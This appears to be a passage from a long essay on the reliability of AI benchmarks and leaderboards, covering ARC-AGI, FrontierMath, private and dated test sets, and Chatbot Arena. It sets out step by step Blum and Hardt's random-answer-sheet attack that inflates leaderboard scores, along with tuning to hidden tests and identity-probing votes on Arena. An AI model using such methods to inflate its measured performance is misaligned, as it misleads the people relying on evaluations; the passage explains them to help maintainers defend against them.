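ARC Prize is watching for a rise in *h*, which makes the gap smaller. But the gap also gets smaller if *d* or *p* falls, and nobody observes the three terms separately. A model that had memorised both sets equally well would show only the gap caused by the difference in difficulty, and so would a model that had seen neither.

The public and hidden sets can differ in difficulty, in either direction. ARC Prize states that the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 are easier than its semi-private tasks, that the two sets of ARC-AGI-2 are closely matched, and that the public games of ARC-AGI-3 are harder than the hidden ones. A model that has not seen either set beforehand should therefore score higher on the public set of ARC-AGI-1 and lower on the public set of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize expects this pattern on ARC-AGI-3, but a reader applying the usual rule would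 suspect a leak. ARC Prize allows for these differences by accepting a different range of gaps for each version.

When scores are high, a small gap between public and hidden results is no longer evidence of a leak. Ten entries on the results page have the same 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. If the public set is easier, a model at that level can still score at most 1.5 points more on it, even if it never trained on the hidden tasks. The gap would also shrink if the hidden tasks had leaked, so it can't reveal a leak on an old, heavily used set, where one is most likely.

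A maintainer can remove much of the difference in difficulty between the public and held-out sets by drawing both in the same way from the same pool. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) did this for questions about Thai law. Its leaderboard ranks 33 models on 500 held-out questions, with 29 or 30 from each of 17 areas of law, and a second set with the same structure was released for public practice. A gap between scores on these two sets would be much easier to interpret than one between scores on two collections of puzzles that different people may have designed at different times.

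Comparisons of this kind cannot detect preparation for the format, because that raises both scores. Keeping items secret also does not prevent training on the test task. Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, was developed after the benchmark and its format had become public, unlike earlier models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles and rewarded exploration and planning, but offers no proof, and Anthropic has not explained the gain. On Witness, another set of interactive puzzle games that its author keeps private, Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. This is weak evidence that some of the improvement was specific to ARC-AGI-3, since the two benchmarks may require different skills.

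### Errors that outsiders can't find

Keeping tasks secret can have drawbacks, as it did with FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the benchmark, and each has a definite answer that a program can check. Epoch sorted them into tiers, with research-level problems in Tier 4, and published only a few samples.

In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. That is a larger share than OpenAI found broken in SWE-Bench Pro, though an error in FrontierMath did not necessarily make a problem impossible. If every error had caused the grader to reject correct answers, no system could have scored above 58% on the old version without cheating, but some of the errors were probably less serious.

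Outsiders were able to audit SWE-Bench Pro, but most of FrontierMath's potential critics could not read its problems. They could see that a model had failed, but could not tell when the reference answer was wrong. A private benchmark depends on its maintainer to look for mistakes, and the maintainer of a respected benchmark has no pressing reason to look.

The correction also made earlier scores harder to compare with later ones. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 and GPT-5.5 about 75%, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, before the correction. The models must have improved a great deal, because corrections alone could hardly explain so large a difference. But we can't know exactly how much they improved unless someone runs the older model on the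 corrected problems. The comparison between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is more reliable, since Epoch tested both with its standard harness.

### Trusting the people who keep the questions

Readers of a private benchmark's results also have to trust the curator not to favour anyone. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. The funding became public that December, around the time OpenAI reported a record score on the benchmark for its o3 model. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement.

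Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied on the forum LessWrong in January 2025 that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was withholding a separate set from OpenAI to check the company's results independently.

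The separate set is a more useful safeguard than the verbal promise not to train, because OpenAI could keep that promise and still use the problems to choose between two versions of a model, which would also raise the score. Epoch can test for both kinds of advantage with a set that OpenAI has not seen, as long as its problems are about as hard as the others. This doesn't make up for the failure to disclose. For the first weeks, readers didn't know that OpenAI had the questions and its rivals did not, so they had no reason to ask for such a check.

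Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, worry about a conflict of interest that can arise even when no questions leak. Scale AI, which ranks the models of companies that buy its training data, could design private tests that suit its customers. Even if it doesn't, the same annotators might write training examples and later judge the models' answers, favoring the style they had taught.

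Bansal and Maini tested this possibility with two imaginary data companies. GPT-4o played the annotators at one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the annotators at the other. Each wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then each compared the two trained models on 805 new requests.

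| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

On a chess-style rating scale, Claude rated the model trained on its own answers 81 points ahead, while GPT-4o rated the model trained on its own answers 7 points ahead. Bansal and Maini conclude that both judges were biased towards the model trained on their own answers. The results show that the choice of judge mattered, but not that both judges were biased. GPT-4o's split is indistinguishable from chance, so the Claude-trained model may have been better and GPT-4o biased towards the other, or the two models may have been equally good and only Claude biased. Language models are also imperfect substitutes for human annotators. Bansal and Maini add that they saw no such effect in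 Scale's actual rankings at the time.

The experiment applies to tests where someone judges the quality of answers. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI have fixed correct answers, so a biased judge matters less there than the choice of problems and early access to them.

Bansal and Maini want evaluators to publish their financial ties to the companies they test. ARC Prize, which accepts donations from AI laboratories, now does this. It names all its donors and says that sponsors get no access to hidden tasks and no influence over publication. Staff and board members with an interest in a laboratory, such as shares or a job offer, must stay out of decisions about that laboratory's models. Three outside academics review the testing methods, though not each result. Readers can see who funds ARC Prize but still have to take most of the rest on trust.

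### A simulated market for benchmarks

Researchers can't tell from the real market whether scores would mean more if every benchmark were private, because they can't observe a model's true ability or rerun a year with different rules. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) therefore built a simulation. It contains six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. In some runs language models make the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders, and in others fixed rules do. A run lasts 40 rounds, each standing for a month, and by the end it includes 13 benchmarks.

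Each simulated developer has a level of ability in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. A benchmark gives each area a weight, so a score is roughly the weighted sum of the abilities plus random error. Customers weight the areas by their own needs. Dave and colleagues measure the difference between a developer's published score and how well the developer satisfies the customers whose needs are closest to the benchmark. A positive difference means the score overstates how well the developer satisfies these customers.

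They compared five conditions:

| Condition | What changes |
|---|---|
| Public only | All benchmarks are public |
| Baseline | Eight are public, three partly private and two private |
| Private dominant | Mostly private, with hidden weights that differ slightly from the public ones |
| Private only | All are private, with hidden weights that differ more |
| Matched holdout | Private reporting, but exactly the same weights as the public version |

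The weights need to differ because, in this model, a private set is a slightly different test from its public counterpart. The size of the difference between the two tests represents everything that might separate public and private scores, including leaked items, training on the test task and deliberately awkward private questions.

When the language models made the decisions, switching from all-public to all-private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. The gap widened on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. This happened in all ten runs. When the decisions followed fixed rules, the gap narrowed on 9 of the 13.

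The clinical benchmark shows the mechanism. It gives most of its weight (0.65) to knowledge, but the simulated developers are better at reasoning because more of the benchmarks reward it. Suppose a developer has 0.5 in knowledge and 0.7 in reasoning, and the public test weights them at 0.65 and 0.35. Its score is 0.57. If the hidden test weights them equally, the score rises to 0.60 with no change in the developer's ability. Doctors who need medical knowledge are no better served than before. (These figures, apart from the 0.65, are invented for the example.)

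In general, the change in score is *c* · (*w*<sub>hidden</sub> − *w*<sub>public</sub>), where *c* is the developer's six abilities and each *w* is a set of weights. When Dave and colleagues applied this formula to developers' abilities at the end of each run, it gave the right direction of change on all 13 benchmarks. Using the abilities at the start gave the wrong direction on three, so the developers' investment during the run mattered. When the hidden weights exactly matched the public ones, the pattern disappeared and each benchmark got worse in 40% to 70% of runs.

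These results come from a simulation, and Dave and colleagues present them as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards. They chose the six areas, the benchmark weights and the direction in which the hidden weights differ, and those choices determine much of the outcome. In the runs with fixed rules, adding a specialist benchmark to the opening set stopped the clinical and legal benchmarks from getting worse. The simulation also can't separate the effect of leaked items from the effect of a hidden test with a different balance of topics, so it doesn't estimate how much secrecy protects against contamination.

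It does support the modest advice that maintainers check whether a hidden set covers the same abilities, in the same proportions, as the set they have described publicly. Otherwise they may prevent memorisation but still reward the wrong abilities. Others would find this mistake hard to notice because they can see the description but not the questions.

### New questions with dates on them

A maintainer can continually add new questions instead of keeping old ones secret. LiveCodeBench, started in 2024, collects programming problems from contest sites and records when each was published. A tester can then score a model only on problems published after its training data ended. The dates also help to reveal contamination, because a model that has memorised old problems should do worse on newer ones. LiveCodeBench reports that DeepSeek's coding models did sharply worse on problems published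 after about the time of the models' release.

Such a drop needs the same caution as the GSM1k result, because the later contests may have been harder. The method also relies on developers to report honestly when their training data ends, and a model may have learned from later data in post-training.

LiveBench, also from 2024, applies the idea to a wider range of subjects. It takes questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets, and regularly adds or replaces some of them. Every question has an answer that can be checked without using another language model or a panel of judges. People still have to find, write and test new questions, and there has been little time to discover mistakes in them.

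Some questions need replacing even if no model has seen them, because the correct answer has changed. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found this in their own earlier benchmark of Thai law. Two years after they had built its main part on the laws of 2024, 2.3% of the citations no longer matched the law in force. One concerned the legal age for marriage, which Thailand had changed in its marriage equality act, so the benchmark would mark a model wrong for giving the new age.

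*NitiBench+* kept old cases and attached the date of each decision and the wording of the law on that day. In one case, a woman insured under Thailand's social security scheme had died without a husband, children or parents, and her sister claimed the lump sum. The Supreme Court refused the claim because the law that applied did not include siblings among the heirs. Parliament later added them, so a model that applies today's law will answer that the sister is entitled to the money and be marked wrong.

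Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured the effect on 13 models by giving them the right section of the law in either its old or its current wording. Where Parliament had amended the law, models scored an average of 0.25 points out of 10 lower with the current wording. Scores fell by 0.45 points when the rule itself had changed, but did not fall when only the wording had. On repealed law, they fell by 0.79 points. These losses are modest, but they would affect any legal benchmark that mixes old cases with new statutes. None of the 53 legal benchmarks they checked, from 19 jurisdictions, tested whether a model had used the right version of the law.

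Dating an item in this way fixes its answer permanently, so the item can stay in use and scores from different years remain comparable. Dating does not protect against contamination, so the maintainer still needs a hidden set, and *NitiBench+* has one.

### New versions and the broken time series

Most maintainers replace questions in batches and give each batch a version number. Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark from the last section, has reached version 4.0, and ARC-AGI is on its third. A new version deals with leaks, corrects mistakes and makes a saturated test harder, but each of these changes alters what the score means.

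Scores for the same model can differ enormously between versions, as these entries from ARC Prize show.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Grok 4.7 (September 2026) | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |

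ARC Prize uses two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, so small differences in the last column mean little. But the models' order changes too much between versions for the harnesses to be the only explanation. GPT-5.6 is slightly ahead of Opus 5 on the second version and far behind it on the third. Grok 4.7 trails GPT-5.6 by 31 points on the second version and is slightly ahead of it on the third. The third version, with its unexplained games, tests a different ability from the second, so a single chart of "ARC-AGI progress" across all three versions would combine different measurements.

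The table is useful because ARC Prize ran the same models on all three versions. Running some of the same models on both tests is the usual way to link an old test to a new one. Last year's scores can't be compared with this year's, but if the maintainer reruns last year's models on this year's items, readers can compare the models directly. Rerunning them costs money and is only possible while the old models are still available. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 after three days, and developers regularly retire older models altogether.

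A benchmark's tasks can also change without a new version number. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer through its ordinary screens and menus. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it reported scores on the August 2026 task files, which differ from those in earlier releases of OSWorld 2.0. Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with credit for partial success and 41.7% without it. Anthropic had also run Fable 5 on the new files, where it scored 72.9% and 36.1%, so customers could see the improvement. As the software company Vellum points out, no earlier OSWorld score is comparable with these, which is why Anthropic's table showed no competitor. Anyone who found a rival's older "OSWorld 2.0" score could easily have compared it with Fable 5.1's by mistake.

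Benchmarks that change continuously have the same problem, but it is harder to see. If a model scores 60% on LiveBench in March and its successor scores 65% in September, some of the five points may come from easier questions. For a fair comparison, both models must answer the same questions, and those questions must be newer than both models' training data. Fewer questions meet these conditions with each new model, so the margin of error grows.

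### Problems that nobody has solved

A maintainer can also choose questions that have no known answer. FrontierMath Erdős, from Epoch AI, consists of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch can publish the problems in full without giving away solutions, and it doesn't need a retention agreement with anyone. A correct solution would also contribute to mathematics.

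It can be hard to establish that a problem is unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He had marked the problems as open because he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing ones in the literature. Finding published solutions is useful, but it is a different skill from proving something new. A benchmark item listed as unsolved can therefore still have an answer that could leak, in a paper the maintainer hasn't read.

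Grading is also harder because there is no answer key. If the task is to find an object with certain properties, a program may be able to check the model's example. An expert must check a proof unless it is written in a formal language that a computer can verify. In that case, someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

The scores are also hard to interpret. A score of 5 out of 68 would be poor on an ordinary exam, but here it would mean that a system had solved five problems that specialists had failed to solve. Failure is little evidence of a system's ability, since a problem may be decades beyond anyone's reach or false as stated. Two systems that both score zero may differ greatly in ability.

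Solving a problem also uses it up as a test item. Once somebody publishes a proof, later models can train on it, and a correct answer no longer shows that they could have found the proof themselves. Later systems can't earn credit for the problem in the same way as the first one to solve it, and the problems that remain are likely to be harder. A rising total is good evidence of what AI systems have achieved together, but models from different years don't face the same test.

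## Repeated submissions and tuning to the score

The maintainer gives away a little information about the hidden test with every score, even if no question leaks. Suppose an entrant changes a system and its score rises from 61 to 64. The entrant learns that the change helped on these items and will probably keep it. Some changes kept this way are real improvements, and others only happen to suit the test. After enough rounds, this can lead to adaptive overfitting, in which the system fits questions its developer has never seen and the extra points disappear on new ones.

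### Why later scores are less reliable than the first

Suppose an entrant submits one finished system to a test of *n* hidden items, drawn at random from a large pool. Its true accuracy is the share of the whole pool that it would get right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often the score can be far from this figure:

Pr(|score − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2ε²*n*).

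With 100 items, there is at most a 5% chance that the score is off by more than 13.6 points. With 10,000 items, that margin shrinks to 1.4 points.

Suppose that entrants submit *k* systems, all finished before anyone sees a score. Each system is another chance of a misleading result, so the right-hand side is multiplied by *k*. With 100 systems and 100 items, there is at most a 5% chance that any score is off by more than 20.4 points. With 10,000 systems, that margin rises to only 25.4 points.

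In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) explain why this reasoning fails in a competition. It assumes that nobody used the test to choose the systems, but an entrant who has seen ten scores uses them to build the eleventh system. A safe multiplier has to count every system the entrant might have submitted after every possible sequence of scores. A score on 100 items can take 101 values, so 100 scores can come in 101<sup>100</sup> sequences. With a multiplier that large, the formula's limit on the error is more than 100 points, which is already the largest error possible.

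### A hundred random answer sheets

Blum and Hardt also describe an attack that exploits this weakness without any knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits random answer sheets and keeps only those that score well. The version below is a little stronger because it also uses those that score badly. The test has 100 hidden items with yes/no answers, and the leaderboard reports each sheet's score.

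1. Fill in 100 answer sheets by tossing a coin for each answer, and submit them all. Most will score between 40 and 60.
2. Keep each sheet that scored 50 or more. On each of the others, change every yes to no and every no to yes, so that a score of 46 becomes 54.
3. For each item, count the answers on the 100 sheets and take the majority, tossing a coin if there is a tie.
4. Submit the resulting sheet.

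After step 2 the sheets score about 54% on average, so each has a 54% chance of being right on any given item. Of the 100 votes on an item, about 54 should be right, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is wrong when fewer than 50 votes are right, which happens on about 21% of items. The final sheet should therefore score about 79% on the public leaderboard. On new items it would score 50%, because the coin tosses contain no information about them.

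These figures come from a calculation with the binomial distribution, not from an experiment. The final sheet's error of 29 points is well above the 20.4-point limit that the formula gives for about 100 sheets written in advance, because the attacker uses the earlier scores to write the final sheet.

For other test sizes, the expected public score is roughly Φ(0.8 · √(*k*/*n*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The true accuracy is 50% throughout this table.

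| Hidden items | Score after 10 sheets | Score after 100 sheets | Score after 1,000 sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 79% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 60% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 53% | 60% |

Blum and Hardt simulated their version of the attack with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The score rose steadily with more submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places did not protect against the attack, which works as long as the rounding error is smaller than about 1/√*n*, or 0.016 when *n* is 4,000 labels.

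Ordinary tuning follows the same steps as submitting coin tosses, although no serious entrant does that and few AI benchmarks consist of yes/no questions. A developer tries many small changes, keeps those that raise the score, reverses those that lower it and combines the results. Some of these changes, unlike coin tosses, will be good ideas, but the developer cannot tell from the score which ones raised it by luck.

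### Reporting fewer scores

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's algorithm for running a leaderboard, limits how often an entrant receives a new score. The maintainer sets a margin η. If a new entry beats the entrant's best reported score by more than η, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it keeps showing the old score. With a margin of 5 points, an entrant whose best reported score is 60 still sees 60 after submitting a system that scores 63 or 40. A system that scores 66 raises the displayed score to 65.

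With a 5-point margin, an entrant's score can rise only about 20 times, however many systems they submit. This limits the number of possible score sequences, so the multiplier in the error formula becomes manageable again. A wider margin gives away less information but makes the reported score coarser. The best compromise between the two gives a *leaderboard error* of at most the order of

(log(*kn*) / *n*)<sup>1/3</sup>,

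where leaderboard error is the largest difference, at any time in the contest, between the displayed score and the true accuracy of the best system submitted so far. The number of submissions enters only through its logarithm. Under the ordinary rule, an attacker can make the error grow with √*k*.

The Ladder guarantees an accurate score only for the best entry so far. Blum and Hardt settled for this because earlier work had shown that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can keep every score accurate once entrants have made many more than *n*² adaptive submissions.

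The Ladder's guarantee is weak for small tests. With 100 items and 100 submissions, it allows an error of up to 73 points at 95% confidence, even with the best margin. With 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the limit is about 16 points. These are worst cases, and the Ladder did much better in the simulated attack, where its score stayed within the range expected from luck alone. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach by chance, so random answer sheets soon stop setting records.

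In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) added randomness to the algorithm and improved the rate from 1/*n*<sup>1/3</sup> to 1/*n*<sup>0.4</sup>. But Blum and Hardt proved that no method can get the error below the order of √(log *k* / *n*), even if entrants fix all their systems in advance. A maintainer can only reduce the error further by adding more items.

Entrants can also weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, since each account has its own record to beat. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Competition rules usually forbid extra accounts, but an organiser may not notice them.

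A related method, the *reusable holdout*, is for researchers who check many ideas against one set of held-back data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), the researcher first tries each idea on the training data. An algorithm then compares the result with the held-back data. If the two agree closely, it only confirms the agreement, which reveals a single bit. If they disagree, it returns a figure with random noise added. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single data point can influence an answer. The researcher can ask an enormous number of questions this way, as long as few of them reveal a disagreement. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives a rule of thumb that the number of safe uses grows roughly with the square of the number of held-back items.

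The reusable holdout needs training data and held-back data from the same source. ARC-AGI-1 would not qualify because its public tasks are easier than its hidden ones. The algorithm would report a disagreement between scores on the two sets for almost any system.

### Kaggle's two leaderboards

Kaggle shows entrants ordinary scores but doesn't use them to choose the winner. It divides the test items into two parts without telling entrants which items are in which part. Each submission covers all the items. During the contest, the *public leaderboard* shows scores on one part, and after the deadline, the *private leaderboard* ranks teams on the other. In the simulation with 12,000 labels, this arrangement would have exposed the attacker on the last day, when the final sheet scored about 50% on the private items.

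The private leaderboard works only if its scores stay secret until the contest ends. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends ranking contestants only on items for which nobody has received an accuracy figure. Contestants can still overfit to the public leaderboard, so a public Kaggle score quoted mid-contest may be inflated.

Kaggle also limits how often a team can submit. This reduces *k*, but not by much in a long contest. At five submissions a day, a team could make 450 in three months, enough for the random-sheet attack to reach about 70% on a yes/no test with 1,000 public items. The limit does give teams more reason to test ideas on their own data before submitting.

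### How much overfitting happens in practice

Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 old submissions from 200 teams in Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest, this time using the Ladder. The contest had 3,600 public items and 8,400 private ones. The rankings hardly changed, so the Ladder did no harm, but there had been little overfitting for it to prevent. They suggest that entrants may already use the leaderboard in the way the Ladder enforces. A team that checks only whether its new system is clearly better than its old one ignores most of the noise.

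Other Kaggle contests show a similar pattern. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred of them and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Bönisch and Losaria also conclude, in a study that was not peer-reviewed, that Kaggle's entrants produce models that generalise well on average. The entrants in both studies were mostly trying to solve the problem, so the results don't show that a leaderboard would withstand someone trying to exploit it.

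ImageNet had no private leaderboard during its years as an open benchmark, so Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set in 2019. They followed the original procedure for collecting photographs as closely as they could, then ran existing models on the new photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. If tuning had fitted the models to the old photographs, the models whose scores depended most on tuning should have lost the most accuracy and dropped in the ranking. More likely, the new photographs were slightly harder for every model.

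According to *train test split* (2025), Recht calls a drop of this kind contextual overfitting because it comes from a difference between the new data and the old. A drop counts as adaptive overfitting only if it would also appear on new items from exactly the same source. The post is less optimistic than Recht about benchmark scores in general. It argues that they probably overstate performance by more than an idealized simulation suggests, because researchers search for good settings unsystematically and rarely publish their failures.

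ImageNet may also have held up because its questions have many possible answers. On a yes/no item, a wrong answer reveals the right one, but on an item with 1,000 categories it rules out only one. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) worked out how much this helps in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. For *k* submissions on *n* yes/no items, the worst possible inflation is of the order of √(*k*/*n*). For items with *m* categories, they prove an upper limit of about the larger of √(*k* log *n* / (*mn*)) and *k*/*n*. With 50,000 items and 1,000 submissions, that is about 14 points for yes/no answers and 2 points for 1,000 categories, ignoring constant factors.

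### When the leaderboard is the only guide

Two recent competitions suggest that overfitting depends partly on what entrants can use to test their ideas besides the leaderboard. In one, entrants trained a small add-on for a language model to solve nine kinds of puzzle. The organisers used the same programs to generate the 9,500 public training problems and roughly 500 hidden ones, so entrants could set aside some training problems as their own version of the test. Harsh Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, did this and scored 0.85 on the public leaderboard. His best private score was 0.86, from a submission he had not selected for the final ranking.

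The UMUD Challenge, a Kaggle contest that ended in November 2026, gave entrants no such substitute. They had to measure muscles in ultrasound images, including the length and angle of the muscle fibres. The training images showed where the fibres were but didn't include the measurements. The public leaderboard used 103 images and the private one 206. In *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, Kooklan (2026) analysed his own entry, which finished 69th of 690 teams.

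Kooklan had adjusted many settings by hand after looking at public scores. Of 20 corrections he tried late in the contest, only 9 changed the public and private scores in the same direction, about as many as chance would produce. Most had changed the public score by less than the typical difference between the two leaderboards (0.005 to 0.008). A larger correction, based on the physics of the images, improved both scores. Some scanners stored images in which a pixel covers different distances across and down. Treating those pixels as square worsened the error score by 0.029 on the public leaderboard and 0.037 on the private one.

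This is one person's account of one entry, but few entrants publish such a detailed record of their tuning. It is compatible with Roelofs and colleagues' result. A team can waste its last twenty changes without losing much accuracy, because each change is small. But near the top of a close ranking, a few thousandths can decide who wins. A Ladder with a suitable margin would have hidden most of these late effects, and Kooklan would have lost little useful information.

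### One hundred ARC tasks and 10,000 scores

The early ARC-AGI competitions all used the same private set of 100 tasks. By ARC Prize's count, entrants received roughly 10,000 scores on it. The random-sheet attack would fail on this set because each answer is a whole grid, and a random grid almost never matches the correct one. But entrants could still use the scores to choose between working systems, and the highest of many scores is likely to be inflated by luck.

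Suppose that 10,000 systems each had a 30% chance of solving any task, independently of one another. Their average score would be 30%, but the highest would be expected to reach about 48% by chance. Real entries were far less independent, because teams built on each other's published code and most systems solve the same easy tasks, so luck must have raised the top score by much less. It is hard to say how much less without running the old entries on fresh tasks of equal difficulty.

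In the later competitions, entrants see their scores on the semi-private tasks during the contest and can still tune to those tasks, but the tuning no longer affects the scores that decide the prizes. On other leaderboards, companies can get the same benefit from luck by testing many versions of a model before publishing one.

### Eleven questions about industrial equipment

Organisers of contests for AI agents have more reason than most to use small tests, because an agent may work on one item for minutes and call a model many times, while classifying a photograph takes a fraction of a second. In the 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge, an average run on one item sent about 110,000 tokens to the model. The public phase had 11 items and the hidden phase had another 11.

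*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares the public and hidden scores of each team's best public submission. The challenge tested agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. In one part, teams improved the instructions for planning a job, and in the other they improved the software that carried out the plan. All teams used the same language model.

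| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries compared | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Average hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Rank correlation between the two | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| Largest change in rank | 8 places | 9 places |

Smart Maintenance Crew, the team that led the public ranking in execution, fell from 72.73 to 45.45 on the hidden items. Two other teams rose from 45.45 to 63.64. Smart Maintenance Crew still won the challenge because the final formula gave the public score twice the weight of the hidden one. On hidden scores alone, with the same weights for planning and execution, it would have had about 45 points, and BlueCube, which officially came fourth, would have had 60.

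Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores carried no signal about hidden performance, but 13 entries are too few to support that conclusion. The correlation of −0.13 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.5. Scores were also based on only 11 items, each worth 9 points, so a score near 54% has a standard error of about 15 points. Two such scores could differ widely even without any tuning.

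Adaptive overfitting is a poor explanation for the execution results, because it should have made hidden scores lower on average and they fell by only 1.4 points. The 11.3-point fall in planning is more consistent with overfitting, particularly as the organisers had picked each team's highest public score. But the hidden questions were different, and some may have been harder. For example, one public question was whether the system supported any forecasting models, while its hidden counterpart was what types of time-series analysis the system supported. Most teams also reached their best score within five completed submissions, which left little opportunity to tune.

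Some features of agentic tests make overfitting easier. Many agents pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a team can resubmit an unchanged system and hope for a better result. If a system had a 50% chance of passing each of 11 tasks in every run, its best score from five runs would average about 67%. Each score would be accurate for its own run, but the best one would overstate the system's ability by about 17 percentage points.

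Developers also want more detailed feedback on agents, because a single score doesn't show where a long task went wrong. AssetOpsBench kept its questions secret but marked each submission pass or fail on six criteria for each of the 11 questions, giving teams 66 marks in all. The questions kept the same numbers each time, so a team could see whether a change had fixed question 5 or broken question 10. With feedback on each item, an entrant in the yes/no test with 100 items wouldn't need the hundred random sheets, because one submission would reveal every correct answer.

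## Leaderboards that rank competing models

Unlike a contest, a leaderboard has no deadline after which a final test on hidden data could fix the ranking, because new models keep arriving. Developers can therefore keep using their scores to tune their models for as long as the leaderboard runs.

First place also has commercial value. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by the scores on that leaderboard. A leaderboard's maintainer decides which models can compete. The Stanford team behind HELM picks the models itself. The Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard takes submissions from researchers, but Sayed and Schuldt note that it lists only models that people can still access. ARC Prize keeps separate Verified and Community leaderboards. These choices can change a ranking even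 if the questions and the grader stay the same.

### A blind vote between two models

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a project at the University of California, Berkeley. It became a company in 2025 and is now called Arena. Its main ranking is based on visitors' votes, with no fixed questions or answer key. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the ranking only if the voter did not know which models had answered.

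Voters can cheat on Arena, although it has no answer key to leak. Bansal and Maini showed that a visitor could ask both models who they were and then vote for a favourite. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena strengthened its filter for such conversations in July 2025, when they accounted for less than 4% of votes.

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired comparisons. Each model *i* has a strength π<sub>*i*</sub>, a positive number, and

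Pr(*i* beats *j*) = π<sub>*i*</sub> / (π<sub>*i*</sub> + π<sub>*j*</sub>).

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Two models that have never met can still be compared through opponents they have in common. Arena converts the strengths to a chess-style scale, on which a model with ten times the strength of another scores 400 points more. If model *i* is *D* points ahead of model *j*, then

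Pr(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>).

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A 10-point lead can decide first place, yet voters would prefer the other model nearly half the time. The lead may also be due to chance. In November 2025 Arena began to show a *rank spread* beside each model's place, giving the best and worst places that its confidence interval allows. The best place is one plus the number of models whose whole intervals lie above the model's own. A model listed third with a spread of 1 to 6 could belong anywhere from first to sixth.

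### Choosing the best of several scores

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. If they enter several variants, see the scores privately and release the one that scores highest, luck will inflate its score, as it does for the winner of a contest with many entries.

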